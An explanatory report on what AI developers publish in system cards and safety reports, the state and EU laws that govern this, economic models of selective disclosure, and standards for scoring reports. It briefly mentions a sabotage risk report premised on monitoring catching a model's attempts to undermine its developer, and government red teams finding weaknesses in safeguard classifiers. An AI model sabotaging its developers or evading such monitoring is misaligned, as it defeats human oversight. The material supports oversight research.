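# Do voluntary AI safety reports stay informative, and does external assurance help?

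## What do AI developers publish about the safety of their models?

AI safety reports are public documents in which AI developers describe what a model can do, what harm it could cause and what they have done to prevent it. Most cover large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and companies usually publish the report alongside the model. Customers, researchers, insurers and legislators rely heavily on these reports because most of the testing takes place inside the company. The company also chooses what to test and earns money from the model's release, which raises the question of whether the reports stay informative from one release to the next and whether outside checks help.

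### From the model card to the risk report

The oldest of these documents is the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers attach a one- to two-page record to every machine-learning model they release. They suggested nine headings: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They worried mainly that models work worse for some people than for others. Commercial face recognition had failed disproportionately on darker-skinned women, and this was discovered only after the systems were in use. The most important part of the card was therefore the test results, reported separately for each group (by age, sex or skin type, for example) and for combinations of groups.

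Mitchell and colleagues hoped that standard model cards would let users compare models, which would give developers a reason to publish the cards. But they left much of the content to the developer. Their list of headings was open to change, they accepted that developers might be unable to provide details of training data, and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary techniques.

The system card grew out of the model card, and developers use both names. It usually covers the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. Its main focus has moved from unequal performance to severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A typical card describes how the developer trained the model, then gives the results of tests for dangerous abilities and tests on the safeguards, and the reasons for releasing the model.

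Anthropic's 2026 publications about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described publicly before releasing it, show what readers can learn from such disclosures. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) cites several of them. Readers can compare the model with its rivals using its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Anthropic also reported a large jump in cyber capability, which indicates where the danger has grown. It said that staff widely used the model in the later stages of its development, so any risk from internal use began well before release. Anthropic put the average productivity gain among its staff at a factor of four. This figure helps readers judge how much AI is speeding up AI research, but its reliability depends on how many people Anthropic asked and what they took as their baseline.

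A system card describes one model at one date, while a safety framework sets out the developer's standing policy on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers rewrite these policies, Zhu (2026) finds that they share the same basic structure. The developer defines levels of dangerous capability, commits to testing whether a model has reached one, and specifies what follows if it has. Readers have to compare the system card with the framework to check whether the developer kept its commitments.

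In a risk report, the developer also argues for a conclusion about how much risk remains. It might argue that a model lacks the skill to sabotage the developer's work unnoticed, that monitoring would catch most attempts, and that the remaining risk is therefore low. Critics can then challenge a particular step, which is hard to do with only a list of scores. Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report is an example. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic worked on it with METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, sharing existing internal documents and answering METR's questions in writing and in conversation.

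All these documents use the term "capability evaluation", which means a test of what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a computer program. The test measures performance under particular conditions, so a low score can come from a weak model or from a weak test.

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, further training or repeated attempts. A model that fails a task once may solve it on the fiftieth try, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the testers tried.

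A threshold is the level of capability at which a developer has committed in advance to treating a model as dangerous. If a model reaches it, the developer is supposed to take the steps set out in its safety framework, such as tightening security or delaying release.

A safeguard is a measure that makes harm less likely even when a model has a dangerous ability, such as a classifier that screens requests and answers. Testers examine safeguards by attacking them. Charnock and colleagues report that British and American government teams found weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers this way.

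### How publication became customary

No law required developers to publish any of this when the practice began. In July 2023 the White House announced that seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had voluntarily committed to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of their new models, among other things. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that ministers encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the international summit of 1 and 2 November 2023, and lists processes that such policies might include. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. Zhu counts twelve developers that have published one since.

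By 2025, publishing safety frameworks was an established enough practice for legislators to cite it, though they found it inadequate. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an archived copy of California's law on advanced AI. In its opening findings, the legislature credits the major developers with voluntarily making published frameworks "an industry best practice", but complains that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's legislators adopted nearly the same sentence in the amending bill that the New York State Senate published.

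### What the law requires, and what it leaves open

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that describes their approach to ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using their own models internally. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days.

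The large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps the developer took to follow its framework. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A system card that includes the required information satisfies the duty. The developer may redact trade secrets and material that bears on security if it describes and justifies the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years.

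Developers send some safety information only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All developers under the law must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. California exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from its public-records law. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised, aggregated account of incidents.

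New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Its wording on frameworks and transparency reports follows California's almost line by line, but New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten matters, and a strict regulator could use that phrase to demand fuller descriptions. Developers send internal-use summaries and incident reports to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and they have 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must register by the day the act takes effect, as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. A similar Illinois law starts at the same time and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, adds independent audits.

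In the European Union, the underlying duties come from the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code, published on July 10, 2025, as a voluntary tool that companies can sign and adhere to in order to show that they comply with the Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a website about the law.

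Zhu explains that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must give the EU's AI Office each update of their safety framework. They also prepare a model report, which must cover how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop other models. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies have to publish only summaries of both documents, with high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks companies have a strong incentive to sign because EU regulators assume that a company adhering to the Code complies with the AI Act.

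Much disclosure remains voluntary at the end of 2026. Under SB 53, a developer sets its own thresholds, chooses its own tests, and is only required to publish summaries. It must state how far outside evaluators took part, but the law sets no minimum, so a developer can comply by reporting that they had no involvement. Developers can choose whether to disclose how many attempts testers allowed, which tools they gave the model, and what they found in tests outside the framework. Neither state requires anyone to publish the full argument of a risk report.

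California requires developers below the revenue threshold to publish much less: a web address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output that the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It does not require them to publish test results.

The largest gap is models that stay inside the company. Under both state laws, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without having to publish a report on it. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what developers should disclose or make public about internal deployment.

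These duties make it harder to compare reports over time. A system card from 2024 was voluntary, or at most written under a political promise. A card that a large developer published in March 2026 was partly a compliance document, because under SB 53 publishing the card can fulfill the duty to report. If the later card has a section on outside evaluators and the earlier one doesn't, the law alone may explain the difference.

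But legal liability can also lead developers to use vaguer language. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. Companies therefore have some reason to promise less and to word their promises loosely. The fines are small, however. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it.

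Some of the text developers publish now comes almost directly from statutes. METR (2025) released an example safety framework with sample language that any developer may copy. It drew mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on earlier company policies and SB 53, and METR did not consider it state of the art. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its older policy, and Zhu finds that the framework's promise to explain updates within thirty days repeats the California statute almost verbatim. A fair comparison of what developers published before and after January 2026 must count only what they add beyond legal requirements. Even that comparison is imprecise, because companies knew the content of SB 53 for three months before it took effect.

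### Length, coverage, specificity and informativeness

People who call one safety report better than another may be referring to its length, coverage, specificity or informativeness. Length is the number of words or pages. Coverage is the range of topics the report mentions, however briefly. Specificity is how definite the statements are, and a specific statement names the test, number or condition that would prove it wrong. Informativeness is how far the report lets an outside reader revise and check a judgement about the model's risk.

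A long report can be mostly boilerplate that would fit any model. A report can also cover a topic while saying little about it. For example, the sentence "we assessed cyber risk and found it acceptable" covers cyber risk. This matters for systems that score reports, because coverage is the easiest property to count after length. Specificity is more useful, but some specific facts don't help readers judge danger, such as the release date and list of languages that SB 53 requires, or a score of 97 percent on a benchmark that every leading model has nearly mastered. Charnock and colleagues say that RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of programming and AI research, may be becoming less informative as the strongest models approach the top of the scale. By contrast, if a developer admitted in one sentence that its model had crossed a threshold for biological weapons, that narrow statement would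 change a reader's view of the model more than fifty pages of ordinary results.

Informativeness is the hardest of the four to observe, because it depends partly on what the developer left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, argues that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions hold more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. If a developer ran forty tests and published only the thirty with reassuring results, each with its method and score, the report would be long, broad and specific, but readers could not tell from it that ten results were missing.

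## When does a company have reason to publish unfavourable results?

A developer that controls its own safety report has a reason to leave out bad results. But economists have shown that even a purely self-interested company can do better by publishing them, because readers may think worse of the company if a result is missing than if they had seen the bad result. Whether readers react this way depends on what they know about the company and how carefully they reason.

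Suppose a developer has the result of one safety test, a number between 0 (very dangerous) and 1 (very safe). Readers who haven't seen the result consider every value equally likely. The developer can publish the result or withhold it, but can't falsify it. It wants readers' estimate to be as high as possible, since customers and regulators act on what they believe about the model.

### Unravelling

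A developer will find it hard to keep withholding a result that readers know it has. Suppose results are spread evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and only developers with results above 0.8 publish. The rest average 0.4, so readers who reason correctly assign 0.4 to any silent developer, and a developer with 0.7 gains by publishing. Once everyone above 0.4 has published, the average among the silent falls to 0.2, and a developer with 0.3 has reason to publish too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Smith, illustrates it with students deciding whether to reveal their grades.

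Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. In Milgrom's version, a salesman holds several pieces of data about a product, and a buyer decides how much to buy. The salesman may be as vague as he likes but can't say anything false. He can always reveal everything, so the report he chooses must leave the buyer with an estimate of the product's quality at least as high as the full data would. But the buyer understands the salesman's motives, and his estimates are right on average. Since they are never too low, they can't ever be too high either, so the salesman gains nothing by concealing data.

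The proof needs a strong assumption, as Milgrom points out. The buyer must be able to verify each piece of data and also the statement "I have reported everything I know". Readers of a safety report can sometimes check a published score by running the test themselves, but they have no comparable way to check whether the developer left anything out.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of results. The salesman then reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that every other result is no better than the worst one reported. The same reasoning applies to the developer that publishes only thirty of its forty results. If the scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best thirty will average about 0.62, compared with 0.5 for all forty. Readers can correct for this difference only if they know how many tests the developer ran.

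### When publishing is costly

Unravelling also depends on publication being free. Smith presents a simplified version of a 1983 model by the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia, in which a company bears a fixed cost for publishing any result. That cost might come from verifying the result or from giving competitors useful information. For an AI developer, it could also include the risk that details of a dangerous ability will help an attacker.

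A developer then publishes only if its result exceeds readers' estimate of silent developers by at least the cost of publishing. If results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold for publishing is twice that cost. At a cost of 0.1, for example, developers withhold results below 0.2, so silent developers average 0.1. A developer with a result of exactly 0.2 is indifferent, because publishing would also leave it with 0.1 after the cost. At a cost of 0.5 or more, no developer publishes.

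Readers in this model know that a developer that doesn't publish has a result below 0.2, though they can't tell 0.02 from 0.18. Publication doesn't raise the average estimate across all developers, because higher estimates for those that publish are offset by lower estimates for those that don't. The costs of publishing are therefore a pure loss to the companies, and Smith notes that a company would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. That would give developers a reason to agree to leave a whole subject out of their reports, even if some of them had good results to show.

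### When readers doubt that there is a result

Costs can't explain every omission. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. The explanation that later theorists built on is that a manager may have no information and be unable to prove it, so investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager is uninformed or withholding bad news. Jung and Kwon developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). Similarly, when a safety report omits a test result, readers may not know whether the developer ran the test.

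Let q be the probability that the developer holds a result, and let x be the threshold below which it stays silent. Readers who see no result have two kinds of developer to consider. Those that ran no test make up a share 1−q of all developers, and readers' best estimate for them is 0.5. Those hiding a result make up a share qx, and their results average x/2. The estimate for a silent developer is the weighted average of the two. A developer whose result is exactly x must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so

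x = [(1−q)/2 + qx²/2] / [(1−q) + qx],

which rearranges to

qx²/2 + (1−q)x − (1−q)/2 = 0.

The positive solution is x = √(1−q) / (1 + √(1−q)).

If q is 0.5, the threshold is 0.41. Among 1,000 developers, 500 ran no test, and about 207 of the others have results below 0.41, averaging 0.21. The average for all 707 silent developers is 0.41, so readers assign that value to each of them. A developer with a result of 0.3 gains by staying silent, because readers can't tell it from those that never tested, while a developer with 0.5 gains by publishing.

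| Probability that the developer holds a result (q) | Results it withholds | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | below 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even when readers are 99 percent sure that a developer ran a test, the developer can still hide the worst 9 percent of results, which are the ones that matter most for safety. If q is readers' estimate of the probability that a developer ran the test, the share of developers that stay silent, including those that never ran it, is √(1−q). To halve that share, readers' doubt (1−q) would have to fall to a quarter of its level.

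An outside reviewer can change this by certifying the full list of tests that the developer ran. If a test on the list has no published result, readers know that the developer has a result that it did not publish. For that test q becomes 1 and unravelling resumes, because the developer can no longer claim that it never ran the test. Certifying the accuracy of the published results would not have this effect, because in Dye's model they are already accurate and the problem is the missing ones. The list would have to include abandoned runs and repeated attempts, or a developer could run a test several times and record only the best outcome.

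Even with a complete list, a developer can skip a test that might go badly. Readers would assume an untested model scores 0.5, the average score of tested models, so the developer loses nothing on average by skipping the test and saves its cost. A certified list therefore works best alongside a content standard that specifies the tests every report must cover.

### When readers are too trusting

The argument so far assumes that readers draw the right conclusion when results are missing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested that assumption in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least when they got no repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about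 how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld.

A modest number of trusting readers is enough to stop unravelling. Suppose everyone knows that the developer has a result, but a quarter of readers still assign 0.5 to a silent developer while the rest reason correctly. If the developer cares about the average estimate, it will withhold any result below 0.2, because the careful readers assign 0.1 to a silent developer and the average across all readers is 0.2.

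The finding about feedback is worrying for safety reports because people who read system cards seldom find out what a developer left out, whereas receivers in a repeated game can learn how bad the hidden numbers tend to be. A certified list of tests would help readers only if they thought about the tests with no reported results. A reviewer would help more by stating plainly that certain results were missing and that the developer had them.

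### When the threat of audit produces silence

Outside scrutiny can also reduce disclosure. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) modelled companies that publish good environmental news and hide bad news when an activist might investigate them. They had noticed that activists attacked BP, which advertised its efforts on climate change, more than Exxon, which was openly sceptical about the problem. Activists seemed more ready to punish companies for claiming virtue on partial evidence than for saying nothing.

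In the model, a company has two activities, each of which succeeds with probability r. The company learns each outcome with probability θ before it reports. If it publishes a success without accounting for both activities, the activist investigates. If the activist then discovers a failure that the company knew about, the company incurs a penalty. The activist never punishes silence. A company faces a real choice only when it knows of one success and one failure. It can then publish both, the success alone, or nothing.

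Let a success be worth 1 and a failure 0, so readers' estimates of the total for two activities range from 0 to 2. Consider a company with good prospects (r = 0.8) and patchy knowledge of its own performance (θ = 0.5) that knows it has had one success and one failure. With no threat of audit, it publishes only the success. Readers allow for a possible hidden failure but still estimate the total at 1.67, compared with 1 if it published both results. If the expected penalty for selective publication (the chance of punishment multiplied by its size) rises to 1, the company does best by publishing neither result, and the public no longer learns even of the success. Readers then estimate its total at 1.27, because companies like it usually succeed and more than half of the silent ones know nothing about either activity.

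A company with weaker prospects (r = 0.5) does the opposite. If it stayed silent, it would get an estimate of only 0.67, so under the same penalty it publishes both results and accepts an estimate of 1. When the expected penalty is at least this large, companies with r above 1/(2−θ), which Lyon and Maxwell call "uninformed greens", stop disclosing, while those below it, the "informed browns", disclose fully. Under smaller penalties, some companies still publish selectively, chiefly those with middling prospects, which can gain a lot by announcing a success and lose a lot by admitting a failure.

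The line rises as companies learn more about themselves. It is 0.67 at θ = 0.5 and 0.91 at θ = 0.9, so the company with r = 0.8 would now publish both results. Thorough internal testing therefore makes audits more useful, since readers know that a well-informed company has little excuse for silence. Lyon and Maxwell point out that, for the same reason, companies in their model have no incentive to set up good internal measurement, and they see this as a case for public policies that encourage it.

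How far the warning applies to AI depends on whether developers can stay silent. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose something about catastrophic risk, but they can still stop reporting wherever disclosure is voluntary. Lyon and Maxwell also assumed that the activist follows a fixed rule. If a reviewer criticised unexplained silence as well as selective reporting, companies would have much less reason to stay silent.

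### What changes when reports are repeated

A developer that publishes a system card for one model will soon have to decide what to publish for the next, and readers will compare the two. If the first card included a biological-weapons test, readers will know that the developer can run one and assume that it probably did so again. In the table, this might move q from 0.5 to 0.99. Smith describes a model by Einhorn and Ziv in which a company's chance of holding information carries over from one period to the next, so companies that disclose once tend to disclose again. There is some evidence that managers behave this way. *Structural State Dependence of Voluntary Disclosure Decisions* attributes 70.3 percent of the correlation over time in companies' decisions to issue forecasts to the effect of their past decisions.

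But a company that foresees this will hesitate to publish a test's results for the first time, because any later omission would look more suspicious, and a cautious developer may never start. Bird, an economist at Tel Aviv University, finds a similar split in a model where the cost of disclosure is uncertain. Thinking about the future makes companies with low disclosure costs more likely to disclose and those with high costs less likely.

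Reputation can also give a company reason either to disclose bad results or to stay silent. Managers publish bad news more often than the standard models can explain. Smith suggests they may be building a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they delay. However, Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, shows that a company can also benefit from being known to say little. Such a company conceals some good results along with the bad, so readers become less suspicious when it is silent. If a developer has never reported on a subject, whatever it found, readers can infer little when it says nothing about that subject again.

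A company also chooses when to publish. *Not Only What But also When* extends Dye's model to two results and two periods, using drug trials as an example. The company in this model must consider whether it may later receive another result that it would want to publish. An AI developer could likewise leave a troubling result out of the card at launch and hope to publish it later alongside the results of an improved safeguard.

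Legal exposure already gives developers a reason to word their promises loosely, and it can also lead a company that has been reporting to disclose less. A company that can be fined only for what it says has reason to say less, much as in Lyon and Maxwell's model. It has less reason to stay silent if it can also be penalised for failing to report, as with critical safety incidents under the new state laws.

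The effect of competition is harder to predict. According to Smith, it depends largely on whether good news for the company is also good news for its rivals. A developer that reports strong resistance to misuse may win customers without helping its rivals, so it has reason to publish. But if it explains how a new training method produced a jump in cyber capability, rivals can copy the method. High capability also appeals to buyers but alarms regulators, so it is unclear whether such a result is favourable. Smith cites a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which some companies publish only moderate results, because very good results would make another party more likely to act in a way that harms the company.

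Worsening results lead developers to withhold more of them only if readers don't know that results are getting worse. Suppose q is 0.9 and results have always ranged from 0 to 1, so that developers holding a result withhold the worst 24 percent. Then models become stronger and more dangerous, and the range falls to between 0 and 0.5. If readers still expect the old range, developers keep the threshold of 0.24 and withhold 48 percent of their results. If readers know about the change, they expect worse results from silent developers, the threshold falls to 0.12, and developers again withhold 24 percent. Smith proves the same for normally distributed results, where neither the average nor the spread affects how often companies disclose. Public knowledge that models are becoming more dangerous should therefore limit the increase in withholding, even if that knowledge comes from outside the reports.

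### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these causes would make reports shorter, so a fall in length or coverage doesn't show which one is responsible. The causes differ in which results go missing and when.

| Explanation | What successive reports should look like |
|---|---|
| Unravelling | Developers publish bad results as well as good ones for every test that readers know they ran. |
| Cost of publishing | Omissions cluster in the same sensitive subjects across developers, and reviewers who keep details confidential can still see the results. |
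| Doubt about whether a test exists | New and obscure tests go missing more often than familiar ones, and results appear once an outsider certifies the list of tests. |
| Trusting readers | Results stay missing even for tests that developers admit to running, until critics draw attention to the gaps. |
| Audit that punishes only selective reporting | Isolated favourable results become rarer. Some developers with good prospects publish less, while weaker ones publish more. |
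| Precedent and reputation | Developers rarely drop a test they have published before, and those with no record of reporting stay silent for longer. |
| Legal exposure | Wording becomes vaguer and optional sections shrink around the date a law takes effect, whether the new model's results are good or bad. |
| Competition | Methods and technical details disappear first, while results that attract customers remain. |
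| Worsening results | Particular tests disappear when a model starts to do badly on them, and the rest of the report keeps its detail. |

Testing the last prediction requires some knowledge of the missing results, which might come from an outside body running the omitted test or from the developer releasing the result months later. If the omitted results turn out worse than the published ones, costs that apply equally to good and bad news become a less likely explanation for the omission. But that alone can't establish selective disclosure, because the developer may not have known the result when it wrote the report. Someone has to examine what information the developer had at that time. Lyon and Maxwell make the same point about the activist in their model, who can't tell from the eventual number of failures how many the company knew about earlier.

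## What should a safety report contain, and how can two reports be compared?

Readers notice a missing result only if they know what the report should have contained. Researchers have therefore written content standards, which specify what a developer should disclose and how to score it. The standards differ in how much detail they require, so the same report can score well under one and badly under another.

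### Counting disclosures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in 2023, is a recurring ranking of AI companies by how much they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 the model and its release, and 36 how people use it afterwards. Ten of the 100 deal with the model's risks and the safeguards built into it.

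Each indicator has a name, a one-sentence definition, notes on what a company must do to satisfy it, and an example of a sufficient disclosure. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

The indicators on capabilities show how much the wording matters. In earlier editions, two indicators required developers to define or describe several of their model's capabilities. A sentence such as "Model X is strong at reasoning, coding and conversation" would largely meet that requirement, yet it fits almost any model. In 2025 the team replaced both with one indicator, which requires developers to name the specific capabilities they optimised in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model for particular uses. A developer now has to write something like "we trained Model X to solve competition mathematics, repair faulty software and operate a web browser". A reader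 who learns that a company trained its model to find software flaws can then look for a test of the model's hacking ability. But the change also makes scores harder to compare across editions, because text that earned credit in 2024 may earn none in 2025.

The team made other indicators more precise by asking for a fixed number of items, such as a company's five largest sources of licensed data. Two scorers are more likely to agree on whether a company has named five sources than on whether it has described its data well.

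The index's total score is a poor measure of how much a company discloses about danger, because every indicator has the same weight. A company earns as many points for disclosing the water it used in training as for disclosing its risk tests. It can also earn points without improving its system card, because the index team asks companies to submit a transparency report written for the index. The team gathered the information itself for six of the companies it scored in 2025.

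### Grading the detail

If a report gets one point for disclosing anything on a subject, a single sentence scores the same as a full account. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) instead rated how much detail was given on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content.

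| Score | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evaluation |
| 1 | A vague mention, such as "We check for X" |
| 2 | A concrete result with little about the method, such as a percentage on a named benchmark |
| 3 | Enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context |

For environmental and financial costs, they adapted the scale to credit figures on hardware and resource use, since there is no benchmark to report.

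The scale is quick to apply, and Reuel and colleagues used it to score 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources. One person scored most items. Two people independently scored a further check sample of 390, and the paper reports agreement statistics. A subject that the developer leaves out scores 0, which lowers the average. Candour alone adds little to the score. An admission that "our model can exhibit bias" scores 1, while a flattering benchmark result scores 2.

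The scale is least precise at the top, where the scorer has to decide what counts as enough detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) tried to settle that question for benchmarks of chemical and biological ability in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. After consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, they published 28 indicators in six categories. For each indicator, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for meeting the further requirements too. Information counts only if it is in the safety report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human comparison score that appears only in the benchmark designers' paper.

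### What STREAM asks for

The first category, threat relevance, has three indicators that connect the test to a danger. First, the developer must name the capability it tested and describe the threat, stating the kind of attacker, the kind of weapon and the help the AI would give. Second, it must say whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges that would count as strong evidence and say whether it chose them before the test. Third, it must print a sample question and answer, with dangerous parts removed, and say how typical they are.

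Nine indicators cover how the test was built and marked. Three apply to every test: the number of questions, the format of the answers, and who wrote and checked the answer key. The other six apply only to open-ended answers. If people mark them, the developer must describe the markers, the marking process and how far the markers agreed. If an AI model marks them, the developer must identify the model, describe its instructions and say whether anyone compared its marks with those of experts or another automated marker. Automated markers need this check partly because some give higher marks to models from their own family.

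Elicitation has three indicators. The developer must say which versions of the model it tested and whether any was identical to the released version. It must list the safeguards that were active and any attempts to bypass them. It must list the elicitation methods it used and, for full credit, describe them in detail, including any limits on time or text.

The developer must report performance with suitable summary statistics, a measure of uncertainty and results under other conditions, such as with fewer safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the best score to be the most useful statistics in most cases. The best score matters because a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm.

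Five indicators cover what the score is compared with. If the developer tested people, it must report who they were, how it recruited them, how they scored, and how much time and help they had. If it didn't, it must explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying on comparisons with other models, because each new model may look only slightly better than the last even after the series has reached a worrying level.

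The last category, interpretation, has five indicators and covers all the tests together. The developer must state its conclusion about risk and how that affected its decisions. It must also say what evidence would have changed the conclusion, how performance might improve in the next few months, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

No test is subject to all 28 indicators. For example, 20 apply to a multiple-choice test with a human comparison. But McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every indicator that applies.

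None of the leading reports from spring 2025 came close to meeting STREAM, which was published after them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report at least partly satisfied 11 of 23 applicable indicators, and the best in Google DeepMind's satisfied 5 of 19. No report gave a sample question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions.

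The companies could have improved their reports by adopting one another's practices. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory work, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Across all the tests, 16 of the 23 indicators in the tally were at least partly met by at least one company.

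### Comparing scores from different sources

Scores from two reports may not be comparable even when both use the same benchmark. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built a system that gathers published results and shows what information is missing. They organised the information into five stages: test design, preparation, the run, later access and maintenance, and publication. They drew the list from 52 papers on evaluation and then interviewed practitioners about it.

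The system attaches four signals to the results. They show whether settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the documentation is, whether the score came from the developer or an outsider, and whether different set-ups or sources gave different scores. The system also records exactly which part of a benchmark a score refers to. For example, a headline figure for "MATH" may come from a 500-question version of the benchmark or from a single topic within it.

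Ghosh and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have no second score to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. A gap of a few points between two developers' reports may therefore come from the test set-up rather than from the models. Some of the missing information could also reflect limits in the collection, since the system draws on existing databases and automatically generated benchmark descriptions.

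Filling in every field is optional. Ghosh and colleagues argue that long forms duplicate work and that developers have rarely adopted them, so they included only items likely to appear in published material. Their system is easier to apply to thousands of models than STREAM, but it puts less pressure on developers to produce information they haven't published.

| Standard | What is scored | Who scores | Do unfavourable results count? | Check on consistency between scorers |
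|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues | 100 disclosures about a company and its main model | The index team | Yes, equally with favourable ones. Some indicators, such as misuse incidents, concern bad news | Companies can clarify their practices to the team |
| Scale of detail, Reuel and colleagues | Detail on seven social impacts, from 0 to 3 | The researchers, usually one per item | Only for their detail. An omitted subject scores 0 | Agreement statistics from 390 items scored twice |
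| STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues | Up to 28 indicators for chemical and biological benchmarks | Any outside reader | Yes, for the tests in the report. An omitted test isn't scored | Five people tried a draft on two reports, and the team then clarified the wording |
| Evaluation Cards, Ghosh and colleagues | Completeness, source and comparability of published results | Software, using existing databases | Only once someone has published them | Agreement statistics for the literature review, which don't cover the scoring of reports |

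How a standard treats omissions matters most for selective disclosure. Under STREAM, a developer could raise its average score by removing its worst-documented test. Reed and colleagues found that one biology test in OpenAI's o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 indicators and another only 8 of 22. Dropping the second test would have raised the average but given readers less information. A standard with a fixed list of subjects avoids this only if the list is specific enough. Otherwise, a developer could satisfy a requirement to report on "biological risk" by reporting only the test that went well.

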